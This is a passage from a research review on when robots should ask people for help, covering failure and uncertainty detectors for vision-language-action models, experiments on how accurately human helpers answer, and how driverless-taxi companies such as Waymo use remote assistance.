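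| Trigger | Needed steps caught, familiar scenes | Alarms that were justified, familiar scenes | Needed steps caught, changed scenes | First alarm in failed runs | Alarms per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on step labels | 78% | 80% | 43% | Step 5.6 | 0.71 |
| Network trained on run outcomes | 19% | 85% | 10% | Step 7.9 | 0.12 |
| Conformal threshold on one score | 76% | 32% | 10% | Step 6.9 | 0.46 |

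A run lasted about 15 steps, judging by the published alarm rates. The network trained on step labels therefore gave its first alarm a little over a third of the way through a failed run. It gave about seven alarms per failed run, though a good answer to the first might have made the others unnecessary. The network trained on outcomes rarely interrupted a successful run, but it missed most of the steps that needed help.

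In the changed scenes, where a robot has most reason to ask, all three triggers caught far fewer of the steps where it needed help. Adding the changed scenes to the training data helped, and the network trained on step labels then caught 70% of these steps in a test that mixed familiar and changed scenes. But a developer can only add changes that somebody has thought of. Karli and colleagues also say that the step labels are a matter of judgement, because experts can disagree about what counts as progress. Nobody answered the alarms, so the experiment does not show how many runs a person could have saved.

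### Uncertain movements and failed tasks

Uncertainty about the next movement poorly predicts whether the task will fail. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) tested simple thresholds on token uncertainty with another VLA, OpenVLA, in simulated household tasks. The thresholds' balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs flagged and the share of successful runs not flagged, was between 49% and 53%, where guessing gives 50%.

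*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why a robot's uncertainty about its actions can be a poor guide to whether it will complete a task. Suppose the people who demonstrated the task opened and closed the gripper at random while the robot's hand was empty. A model that copies them will be very uncertain about the gripper at those moments, even though what the gripper does then makes no difference to the task. A robot can also move confidently towards the wrong place.

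To fix this, they train a separate predictor on how runs end. After each step, it gives a probability f that the run will succeed. The penalty is (f − y)², where y is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one. If a run fails, a prediction of 0.9 halfway through incurs a penalty of 0.81, while 0.3 incurs only 0.09. They prove that the predictor with the lowest average penalty is a value function, which in reinforcement learning means the expected outcome given everything that has happened so far. They can therefore train it with a standard method that moves each prediction towards the one a step later, and only the final prediction towards the actual result. Using only the VLA's action probabilities, the trained predictor matched or beat an earlier method that uses the model's internal state. This is useful to developers who buy a model and cannot inspect its internal state.

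Park and colleagues also train their detector on outcomes alone, but they aim to find when a run goes wrong. A robot that drops a carrot at the last moment may have done everything before that correctly, so labelling the whole run a failure would give those correct steps the wrong label. The detector instead gives each step a suspicion score, and training pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one. Training also pushes the average score after the sharpest rise in a failed run above the average before it. They report alarms close to where human annotators marked the start of the failure, and balanced accuracy up to 11.7% better than the strongest comparable detector.

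A robot can also use such predictions to choose a better movement without interrupting anyone. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) has a VLA propose ten movements at each step and carries out the one that a trained scorer predicts will be closest to an expert's. Success on simulated tasks rose from 56% to 73%, while picking one of the ten at random gave 57%. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues report a 15% increase for OpenVLA from a similar method. This works well for clumsy grasps, but if the model has mistaken an inhaler for a bottle, the robot may still put it in the bin.

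### A cup of a different colour

In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) trained a VLA called π0.5 on 50 demonstrations of a physical robot arm putting a green cup in a box, then tested the arm with a black cup.

Their detector makes four copies of the model, each with small random changes to its weights, and compares the movements they propose. The copies should agree when the training data made clear what to do, but may disagree when it did not. Only the original model controls the robot. The detector raises an alarm when the disagreement exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set so that at most 5% of successful runs with familiar objects should trigger it.

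They scored 50 recorded runs with the black cup, 30 successful and 20 failed. The AUROC, the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, was 0.862. Balanced accuracy was 82.5%. If the error rate was the same for both groups, the detector missed three or four of the 20 failures and raised about five false alarms in the 30 successful runs. In the failures it caught, the alarm came about halfway through the run on average, when the robot may already have been holding the cup.

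A detector that measures unfamiliarity directly did better, with an AUROC of 0.948 and a balanced accuracy of 90.8%, though its alarms came later. It uses a network trained to imitate another network's outputs on familiar inputs, so a poor imitation suggests an unfamiliar input. Across twelve sets of simulated tasks, however, the same detector averaged only 0.736, compared with 0.866 for the method based on altered copies. Lee and Har suggest that unfamiliarity and failure are more closely related when a robot has only one task.

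In those simulated tasks, changing an object's appearance was often harmless. The robot still succeeded in 86% of runs on average when objects had a different colour, texture or size, but in only 27% when familiar objects were in new positions. In one failure, it picked up a bowl correctly and put it where the plate had been during training. Karli and colleagues changed both positions and objects, so their triggers may have performed worse more because of the new positions than the new objects.

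### Stopping or handing over the task

*SentryVLA* also includes a monitor that pauses the robot without asking anyone. It measures how far the model's internal state is from the states recorded during normal work. Lyu and colleagues tested it on an arm working near the edge of its reach. Without the monitor, all 20 trials ended in a protective stop, in which the robot's own safety system halts it. With the monitor, only four trials ended that way, and in the other 16 the robot paused before it reached the danger area. The test could not show whether the monitor also causes needless pauses, because every trial without it ended in a protective stop.

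The monitor works better on some tasks than on others. On tasks left out of the detector's training, its AUROC was 0.965 in one group of simulated tasks but between 0.58 and 0.71 in three other groups.

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing what happens after a robot asks for help, although the help comes from a stronger robot model rather than a human. Before a task starts, the weaker model's software calculates uncertainty from how well the model's training demonstrations cover the scene. With one demonstration, the uncertainty is roughly 1 minus the square of the similarity (from 0 to 1) between the demonstrated scene and the new one. A similarity of 0.9 gives an uncertainty of 0.19, and 0.1 gives 0.99. With many demonstrations, the calculation also accounts for how much they overlap. The most uncertain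 scenes go to the stronger model.

On a standard set of simulated household tasks, this was good at picking out tasks with few demonstrations, but so was counting the demonstrations for each task. It was much worse at picking out difficult starting positions within a task, where the best method scored 0.11 on a scale from 0 for random choice to 1 for perfect hindsight. Part of the difficulty is luck. After ten rounds of extra training, 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs from the same starting position, and no measure taken beforehand can predict that variation.

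The method did better when the researchers altered the scenes and instructions. The stronger model, which had been trained on these alterations, succeeded in 71% of the altered cases, compared with 58% for the weaker one. Using the best uncertainty measure, the weaker model could hand over about 24% of the cases and the pair would come within two percentage points of the stronger model's success rate. If the cases were chosen at random, it would have to hand over more than 80% to do as well.

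The benefit of handing over depended on what the stronger model was good at. With the wrist camera blacked out, the stronger model succeeded half the time and the weaker model never did. With the target partly hidden, the stronger model did 9 points worse, so handing over would have been a mistake. The benefit of asking a person also depends on what they are good at, and they may be no better than the robot at interpreting a blurred picture. Keller and colleagues also found that unfamiliar input was not always harmful. Mild image noise raised the uncertainty measure for the wrist camera without reducing success, and some changes that lowered success by about 40 points were only moderately detectable.

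### Looking and touching before asking

None of these systems looks at the object again or touches it before asking. In KnowNo's tests, another look would rarely have helped, because the missing information was something only a person knew. It could help with an object such as an inhaler, where the information is on the label.

Robots gathered evidence by touch long before they planned with language models. In *First Contact* (2003), Paul Fitzpatrick described how Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT, separated objects from their background by poking them. While an object stands still, a camera image may not show where it ends and the table begins. When the robot's arm knocks it, the parts that move together belong to the object, so the robot needs no earlier training on that category. Poking gives the robot the object's outline but not its name, and it is unsuitable for objects such as a full glass,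 which could spill.

The harder decision for today's robots is when looking would be more useful than asking. Da Silva Barros and colleagues have designed a way to compare the two but have not tested it. Keller and colleagues measure unfamiliarity separately for each camera, the instruction and the position of the arm, which could help a robot decide. When they blacked out the wrist camera, the measure for that camera detected the change perfectly, while the measures for the other inputs did no better than chance. A robot could then check the camera. If only the instruction were unfamiliar, it could ask the person to rephrase it.

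Sometimes each input is familiar but the combination is not. Keller and colleagues gave the model an instruction from another training task, whose objects were absent from the scene. Measures that treat each input separately did no better than chance, but one based on the model's combined representation detected every mismatch. The combined measure could address the failures in Hou and colleagues' tests, where models carried out a familiar task even though the instruction named something absent. Using these signals to choose between looking and asking is still only a proposal.

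### What the experiments show about unknown objects

The table compares the main experiments. Only the two by Ren and colleagues measured success with and without answers to the robot's questions.

| Study and robot | Task | Novel objects | Helper | Success without help | Success with help | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, physical arm | Sort toy food | No | Simulated preferences, answers assumed correct | 38% | 74% | 58% of steps |
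| Ren and colleagues, physical mobile robot | Put away or throw out kitchen items | No | Answers assumed correct | 51% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Karli and colleagues, physical arm | Four toy-kitchen tasks | Some, mixed with moved objects | None | Not compared | Not tested | Alarms at 47% of steps in failed runs, 5% in successful ones |
| Lee and Har, physical arm | Put a cup in a box | New colour only | None | 30 of 50 recorded runs | Not tested | Alarms scored afterwards |
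| Lyu and colleagues, physical arm | Work near the edge of its reach | No | None, the robot pauses | 20 of 20 ended in a protective stop | 4 of 20 ended in a protective stop | Paused in 16 of 20 |
| Keller and colleagues, simulated arm | Household tasks with altered inputs | No | Stronger robot model | 58% | 71% if it hands over everything | About 24% is nearly as good |

The evidence that asking for help works is strongest for ambiguous instructions. The robot can list the possible meanings, and the person who gave the instruction knows which one is right. For clumsy or misdirected movements, there is good evidence that software can detect many failures before a run ends, but no experiments have tested how often a person could then rescue the task.

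There is very little evidence on unknown objects. Karli and colleagues did not separate the new objects from the moved ones. With Lee and Har's black cup, the correct action was exactly the one the robot had learned for the green cup. An inhaler, by contrast, calls for a different action from any in the robot's training.

This difference also affects detectors trained on failed runs, which learn to recognise runs where the robot did not complete its task. Suppose the care-home robot picks up the inhaler neatly, drops it in the bin and leaves an empty table. That run meets the usual criterion for "clear the table", and each movement contributed to the success. Nothing in the detector's training would lead it to raise an alarm unless someone had marked similar runs as failures.

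Detectors of unfamiliarity do not need such labels, so they are a more promising way to get the robot to ask about the inhaler. They work only if the model represents an inhaler differently from a small bottle. Keller and colleagues' method relies on this difference but does not enforce it. The detectors would also have to flag the inhaler as unfamiliar before the robot drops it into the bin.

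## Studies of the people who answer the robot

If the care-home robot flags the inhaler and asks a nurse, the outcome depends on her answer. Ren and colleagues assumed that the helper answers correctly, but with the penalties used earlier, asking is better than leaving the object alone only if the helper is wrong less than 8% of the time. Experiments with real people have found error rates above and below 8%, and the rates depend heavily on what the machine shows or suggests to them. Few of these experiments asked people to name an object that a robot could not recognise, so some of the evidence below comes from radiology, baggage screening and driving, and may not apply to robots.

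### Getting an answer at all

*Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) describes a human helper by two probabilities. Availability is how likely the person is to answer, and accuracy is how likely an answer is to be correct. One of the paper's simulated helpers has 70% availability and 50% accuracy, so a robot that asks this helper gets a right answer 35% of the time, a wrong answer 35% of the time and no answer 30% of the time.

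They also point out that a robot can't treat a person like a noisy sensor, which it can read several times and average. A nurse who mistakes the inhaler for a perfume bottle will probably give the same answer if the robot asks again. Asking a second nurse would add more information, provided she has not heard the first answer.

Their robot learns both numbers while it works. After 5,000 simulated runs, it estimated the availability of two helpers at 67% and 41%, when the true values were 70% and 40%. A care-home robot might take years to ask one nurse that many questions. The method also judges each answer partly by how well it matches what the robot already believes. If it were used for identifying objects, it would lower its rating of a nurse who correctly said "inhaler" when the robot was confident that it saw a bottle.

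Several people in an office building at Carnegie Mellon University were willing to help a robot, but their schedules limited when they could, and the nearest person was not always available. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso therefore argue that a robot should go and fetch someone if nobody is near the place where it needs help. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues model a person's general helpfulness separately from the circumstances of the request. In their user study, a robot planning with this model asked for help less often than one using simpler models and still received more help on average.

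### Wording and context

*Ask The Right Question* (Goodwin, 2012) describes two experiments by Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey on how a robot should question people who are not supervising it. In one, participants built structures from blocks while a toy robot asked them about shapes. In the other, a mobile robot led participants through a building and asked for help working out where it was. The participants had limited time and could ignore the robot, which an experimenter secretly controlled.

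The researchers varied four kinds of information the robot could add to its question: what was around it, its own guess, how uncertain it was, and feedback about its sensors. The same combination produced the most accurate answers in both experiments. It also beat the combination that specialists in human-robot interaction had predicted would work best, so developers should test the wording on people instead of relying on their own judgement. According to Goodwin, people answered more carefully when the robot expressed uncertainty, although they did not seem to notice the uncertainty.

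People can also misjudge what sort of answer a robot understands. Brown University's *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently* (2017) describes an experiment in which a robot fetched objects that people asked for and checked with them only when it was unsure. It was faster and more accurate than both a version that always asked and one that never did. The robot understood only the names of objects, but participants believed it also understood phrases such as "on the left", and some thought it was tracking their gaze. A nurse with the same impression might answer "the thing beside the cup goes in the drawer", which the robot could not use.

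How people give their answers also matters. Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt (2025) compared three ways for people to tell a robot where an object might be. Ranking the possible places was quicker and easier than entering precise information, while painting likely areas on a map gave the least accurate results. Ranking may be harder when the robot asks what an object is, since a nurse who does not recognise a device has no candidates to rank.

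### Describing an object the robot cannot name

A robot that can send a photograph does not need to describe an unknown object, but a weak network connection may rule that out. Schneider, Krause and colleagues, in *Generating Human-Understandable Descriptions of Novel Objects for Verbal Interactions with Edge-Based Robots*, built a system for this situation:

1. A depth camera records the object's shape, and a small neural network approximates it with up to three simple solids, such as a rod and a disk.
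2. Fixed rules turn the solids and their positions into words, giving "a long rod with a disk at the bottom".
3. The system measures how far the simple solids lie from the recorded shape. If the mismatch is too large, it can decline to describe the object.

The numbers that define the solids take up 96 bytes, compared with about 12,600 for a compressed photograph. The receiving computer can also draw the solids as a schematic picture.

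Schneider and colleagues tested the descriptions online with everyday objects and copies of machine parts. Participants read a description and chose the matching object from four photographs, so guessing would have given 25% accuracy. A separate group did the same with descriptions by GPT-4o. In some questions of the picture test, participants instead saw an object and chose the matching schematic picture from four.

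| What participants received | Participants | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| Text from the robot's system | 100 | 88% |
| Text from GPT-4o | 50 | 79.75% |
| Schematic picture | 100 | 97% |

GPT-4o had to describe objects without naming them or their parts, since it would otherwise have written "power drill". Much of its lower score comes from one small gear, which it described as a cone. Schneider and colleagues report that 73% of participants could not identify the gear. Without it, GPT-4o's average would have been about 87%.

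If the error rates were the same in a care home, asking with a text description would have an expected loss of 16 (4 for the question and 12 for wrong answers), compared with 12 for leaving the object alone. Asking with a schematic picture would have a loss of 7. Care staff would probably do worse than these participants, because they would have to name the object without four photographs to choose from. The participants were also all native English speakers with normal or corrected vision.

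### A wrong suggestion

A robot could ask a nurse "Is this a bottle?" instead of "What is this?" The first question is easier to answer, but the suggestion may influence the nurse's answer.

Experiments on whether robots influence people this way have had mixed results. Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* describes interviews in which the questions mentioned objects that witnesses had not seen. These misleading questions reduced the accuracy of recall by 40% when humans asked them, but had no effect when a small humanoid robot read the same script. A radio report by Bard covers an experiment in which humanoid robots suggested wrong answers to extremely easy questions. Adults did not follow the suggestions, but 74% of the children's wrong answers matched them.

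An unfamiliar medical device is hard to identify. In a game with no objectively correct answers, players who saw the choices of three robots changed their own to match 29% of the time, compared with 6% for players who did not see them. Many players stopped following the robots after the robots made a mistake.

A study of radiologists provides stronger evidence about expert judgement, though it used software instead of a robot. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced group graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%. Grading a scan is harder than recognising an inhaler, so a nurse who knows the device well would probably be better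 at resisting a wrong suggestion, but she might do no better than the radiologists with a device that is new to her.

The robot's guess is least useful for unknown objects. "Is this a bottle?" is a reasonable question about a half-covered bottle, but it can only mislead when the object is the inhaler. The robot would therefore have to tell whether an object is partly hidden or unknown before choosing its question.

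### Short lists of candidates

A robot that lists several candidates strikes a compromise between suggesting one answer and asking an open question. People in experiments have preferred such lists, even where a yes-or-no question would have been more efficient. This preference doesn't show whether lists help people answer accurately, which researchers have tested mainly with sets of labels from conformal prediction, the method behind KnowNo's questions.

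Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised experiment on tasks that included classifying images. Some participants received conformal sets, which are lists of possible answers that get longer as the model becomes less confident. Others received lists of a fixed length, with the same guaranteed probability of containing the right answer. Participants were more accurate with the conformal sets, perhaps because the length of a set indicates how hard the case is.

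*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports more mixed results from a large online experiment. On easy images, people who saw conformal sets were no more accurate, and sometimes less accurate, than people who saw the model's single best guess or a fixed number of guesses. The sets had some advantage on images unlike the model's training data, especially when the sets were short. Those images still showed things from the model's categories, so they were closer to the half-covered cup than to the inhaler.

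The two experiments are compatible because one compares two kinds of list, while the other shows that a list may add little when people would have recognised the object anyway.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, compared a system that makes people choose from a list of suggested labels with one that lets them pick any label. Across 2,751 participants, the restricted system led to better decisions, contrary to common intuition. When people overruled the list, they were evidently wrong too often for the extra freedom to help.

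This result depends on the right answer usually being in the set. A nurse restricted to "bottle" or "cup" could not identify an inhaler, however well she knew the device. KnowNo's extra option for anything not listed avoids this problem, but it also gives people the freedom that lowered accuracy in the experiment. A reasonable compromise would be to offer a restricted list when the robot has good reason to consider an object familiar, and to ask an open question otherwise. Neither experiment tested this.

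### Rare mistakes and helpers who arrive late

A care home could instead have someone check every label the robot assigns. As the robot improves, its mistakes become rarer and the checker may become worse at catching them.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. They also gave up sooner when tools were rare, because they had learned that there was usually nothing to find. A later experiment found a similar effect in newly trained airport screeners.

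Some of these misses may be accidental key presses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people take back their last response, and most of the effect disappeared. But when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) repeated this with harder, more realistic baggage images, people still missed many rare targets. An undo button is easy to add and probably worth having, but it won't help a checker who doesn't notice the mistake.

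Checking a robot's labels differs from searching a bag because the robot can draw a box around the inhaler, so the checker does not have to find it. She still has to notice one wrong label in a long run of correct ones, and the habit of expecting to find nothing could affect this task too. If the robot asks only about objects it has flagged, a larger share of the cases she sees are real problems, but she never sees the unknown objects that the robot was confident about.

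A person who answers only occasional questions has to work out each situation from the beginning. The best-known measurements of how long this takes come from driving. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control when asked to in non-urgent conditions. A remote helper who only answers a question doesn't have to take hold of a steering wheel, but hasn't been sitting in the scene and may see it through a single camera. The driving times suggest that a robot should allow for large differences between helpers, but they can't be used to set a time limit for a nurse looking at a photograph. Remote helpers also make mistakes, as one did about a school bus in Austin.

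### How many questions people tolerate

*An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) tested how much a robot's rule for asking affects the number of questions it asks. The robot, CoBot, guided visitors between meetings. When it lost track of where it was, it asked the visitor to click on a map.

To measure its uncertainty, CoBot checked whether its estimates of its position were widely spread and whether they implied different next actions. On a schedule of twelve meetings, it asked 62 questions when either test could trigger one and 8 when both were required. The schedule took 2,015 seconds in total with the either-test rule, compared with 1,692 for a version that never asked. Requiring both tests took 1,653 seconds, 39 fewer than never asking.

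Waiting for answers took exactly eight seconds per question under every rule, which suggests a fixed allowance instead of measured human response times. If real answers took 13 seconds, the second rule would lose its advantage.

The second test is useful beyond navigation. If the care-home robot cannot tell whether an object is a plate or a bowl, it does not need to ask, because both go to the dishwasher. It should ask when the possible answers would lead to different actions, as they would for a bottle and an inhaler. But it can apply this test only to possibilities it has considered, and those may not include the inhaler.

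Five real visitors then used CoBot on a schedule of four meetings. Four said it asked too many questions. Three of them would still use it again, but the fourth, who gave it the worst rating for this, would do so only if it asked fewer. Five people are too few to set a limit on how many questions a robot should ask. They were also all getting guidance from the robot in return, whereas a nurse who answers questions about somebody else's table benefits less.

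People may mind questions less when they are deliberately teaching the robot. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people taught concepts to a humanoid robot that asked questions at every turn, under certain conditions, or only when the teacher invited one. They preferred all three to a robot that never asked, and the robot learned better when it asked questions. Each way of asking had its own drawbacks.

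People lose confidence in a robot that keeps asking about the same object. In *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, 2023), 60 people taught household objects to a robot over 300 sessions. When the robot forgot objects it had already learned, participants' ratings of its trustworthiness, competence and usability fell over the sessions. Their workload ratings did not change, so a questionnaire about effort alone would not have shown this decline. Participants visited the robot repeatedly, which is still different from living with one for months.

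### What to build into the question

For the inhaler, these studies support showing the nurse the object and its surroundings, telling her that the robot is uncertain, and asking her only when her answer could change what the robot does. The evidence for pictures over text comes from schematic drawings, but a photograph contains more information and should work at least as well. People's reactions to the forgetful robot are also a good reason to save her answer.

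Leaving out the robot's guess is more a matter of judgement. The radiologists did well when the suggestion was right, so withholding a good guess also takes away useful help. Developers would have to weigh that help against how often the robot guesses wrong about the objects it asks about, and the published tests do not measure this for a care home.

Advice on checking the nurse's answer also rests largely on opinion. *Incremental Learning for Robot Perception through HRI* (Valipour, Perez and Jagersand, 2017) describes a robot that labels a multimeter "cell phone" and learns the right name when a person points at the object and corrects it. The system takes the person's label as correct. Bontempelli, Busso and colleagues (2025), in *Help the machine to help you*, assume instead that people's labels often contain errors. Their method, developed for digital assistants, compares a person's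 labels with data from phone sensors, and they evaluated it with the people who had supplied the labels. A robot could likewise question an answer that conflicts with an object's size or weight, or ask a second nurse before it moves anything that might be medicine. Both precautions seem sensible, but they add questions, and the experiments above do not show how many a busy nurse would answer carefully in a shift.

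## How human review works in deployed robots

Thousands of robots already ask people for help in everyday service. The best-documented are Waymo's driverless taxis. Much of the detail dates from early 2026, when Aurora (2026), Waymo and five other developers of driverless vehicles answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey about their remote staff. They described their procedures at length but did not disclose how often their vehicles ask for help or how often remote staff give wrong answers, so outsiders cannot calculate how well asking works.

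### A request from a driverless taxi

Waymo calls its system remote assistance, the industry's term for information or advice from a person elsewhere who does not steer the vehicle. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and the company's letter to Markey describe a request roughly as follows:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as traffic cones in an unusual arrangement at a construction site. It sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently carry on.
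2. Software passes the request to a free agent who has a certificate for that type of question.
3. The agent looks at live pictures from the outside cameras and a 3D drawing of what the car has detected. The agent can also rewind the pictures to see what happened before.
4. The agent answers, for example by confirming which lane the cones close. In harder cases, the agent can ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it.
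5. The car checks the answer against what its sensors show at that moment, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.
6. The agent returns to a pool and waits for a request from any car. If the car has stopped and still cannot continue, roadside staff may have to fetch it.

The car stays in control while it waits, and Waymo says that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. If so, asking delays the car much less than it would delay a robot that stops work until somebody replies. The care-home robot could likewise send a nurse a picture of the half-covered cup and move its camera for a better view while it waits. This would save less time with the inhaler, because looking further would not tell the robot what to do with it.

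Waymo's agents receive a request only when the car's software classifies a situation as ambiguous. They do not watch the cars for mistakes, so if the software confidently misidentifies an object, no agent sees the image.

Agents also have duties besides answering questions about the road, the simplest of which is checking whether a car is occupied or dirty. A more experienced group in the United States, the Event Response Team, handles collisions, police and towing. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, an agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

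### How many helpers a fleet needs

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provided more than 400,000 rides a week. The median one-way transmission delay between a car and an agent was about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The whole exchange, including the time an agent takes to look and respond, averages "a matter of seconds", according to Waymo's letter.

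The fleet has since grown to around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October 2026, according to Herger (2026) in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*. If 70 agents were still on duty, there would be about 60 vehicles per agent, up from 43 in February. But Waymo may have changed the number of agents. It told Markey that staffing would follow the rate of requests, and it says requests per mile have fallen.

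Because the request rate is secret, any staffing calculation has to be hypothetical. The number of agents busy on average equals the number of vehicles, multiplied by the requests each makes per hour and the seconds each request takes, divided by 3,600. For 3,000 vehicles, all on the road:

| Each vehicle asks | Time per request | Agents busy on average |
|---|---|---|
| Once an hour | 20 seconds | 17 |
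| Once an hour | 2 minutes | 100 |
| Every 14 minutes | 20 seconds | 71 |
| Every 5 minutes | 20 seconds | 200 |

If seventy agents each took 20 seconds per request and never paused, they could answer about five requests for every Waymo ride. The published staffing figures therefore don't show whether the cars almost never need help or need it several times per ride.

A company also needs more agents than the average workload would require, because requests do not arrive evenly. In the first row of the table, 17 agents would be busy 98% of the time. Under the usual assumptions for call centres (random arrivals and variable handling times), about 90% of requests would wait, and the average delay would be 54 seconds. With 25 agents, about 4% would wait.

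Those assumptions fail when one event makes many cars request help at once, as happened in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but occasionally ask an agent to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and the spike in requests created a backlog that delayed some answers, which added to the congestion. According to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, Waymo told a city hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency services, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes behind Waymo vehicles.

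Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 3,000 cars each start sending a request every ten minutes, and each request takes an agent 20 seconds. That makes 18,000 requests an hour, but 70 agents can answer only 12,600. After half an hour, 2,700 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then waits about 13 minutes. Cars would shorten the queue if they resolved problems without an agent, but they may not be able to if they are all stuck behind one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Clearing them could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if each agent handles one car without considering the others.

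Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, expects similar trouble in Washington, where motorcades, protests and road closures are common. In Colorado Politics' *What happens when robotaxis meet motorcades in DC?* (2026), she predicts traffic jams unlike any the city has seen. Waymo replies that it has prepared by driving more than 300,000 miles there with a person behind the wheel. Whether or not she is right, the San Francisco backlog shows that a helper who is nearly always available may be unavailable when a whole fleet meets the same unfamiliar situation.

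### What seven companies told a senator

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox in February 2026. His office published the findings the following month in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles receive help. The table combines the letters with later correspondence that his office reports.

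| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case | Location of agents | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | Not published | United States and the Philippines | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | United States | No |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not published | United States | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published | United States | No |
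| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms | United States | No |
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | United States | No |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | United States | Yes, up to 10 mph |

Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. The operator can take over only at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits the speed to 10 mph. Waymo has a more restricted tool. A US agent could use it to prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. In February, Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training.

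Markey's office treats the range of delays as a serious safety problem. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. The concern is well founded for remote driving, since a car at 10 mph travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds and Tesla has not disclosed its delay. There is less reason for concern when a person only answers a question, because sending a request to the Philippines and back adds about a fifth of a second to an exchange that already takes several seconds. The time agents need to understand the scene and any time the request spends in a queue probably matter more.

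The companies give several reasons for not disclosing how often their vehicles make requests. Waymo calls the number a trade secret and says it is not material to judging its system. May Mobility says that comparisons could mislead because companies count requests differently. Comparisons could also mislead because a car that asks for confirmation when it is already confident will ask more often than a reckless one. Markey had also asked what share of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's plan. The companies withheld that figure too, although it would help separate routine confirmations from cases where the vehicle needed correcting.

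Motional came closest to providing a measurement. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual static obstacles, the category closest to an unknown object on a table. By March 2026 the share was about 6%, which Motional attributes to better lane changing and avoidance. This is encouraging, but the share alone doesn't show whether vehicles request help less often. The total would have fallen by 89% if other kinds of request had stayed constant, but if those had risen, vehicles could now be requesting help as often as before about different problems. The drop also doesn't show that vehicles recognise more obstacles, since they can get around an obstacle without recognising it.

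### Whether a vehicle can reject bad advice

According to Markey's office, every company claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. In one example from Waymo's videos, an agent suggests a route and the car waits to take it because a cyclist is about to enter the path. Zoox says its vehicle will not act on guidance based on outdated images if that guidance conflicts with what is there now.

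This protection is plausible for advice about where to drive, because the car's sensors can check whether a path is clear. It is weaker when the car asks for a fact it cannot determine itself, because it may have no good grounds for rejecting the answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that a Waymo car in Austin asked an agent in Michigan whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. A care-home robot would have the same weakness. It could reject a nurse's instruction to move its arm through a lamp, but if she mistook the inhaler for a perfume bottle, it would have little basis for rejecting her answer.

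The companies also say that their vehicles remain safe if nobody answers. An Aurora truck would pull off the freeway, and a Motional car would move to a safe position or stay in one. Markey's office objects that a vehicle that stops when it loses contact still needs people to continue its journey, and that the companies assume it can find a safe place without guidance. Stopping may still prevent crashes, as the companies claim, but safety and service need separate measures. One car waiting at the kerb is a small nuisance, but dozens waiting at dark traffic lights can block the streets.

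### The quality of the answers

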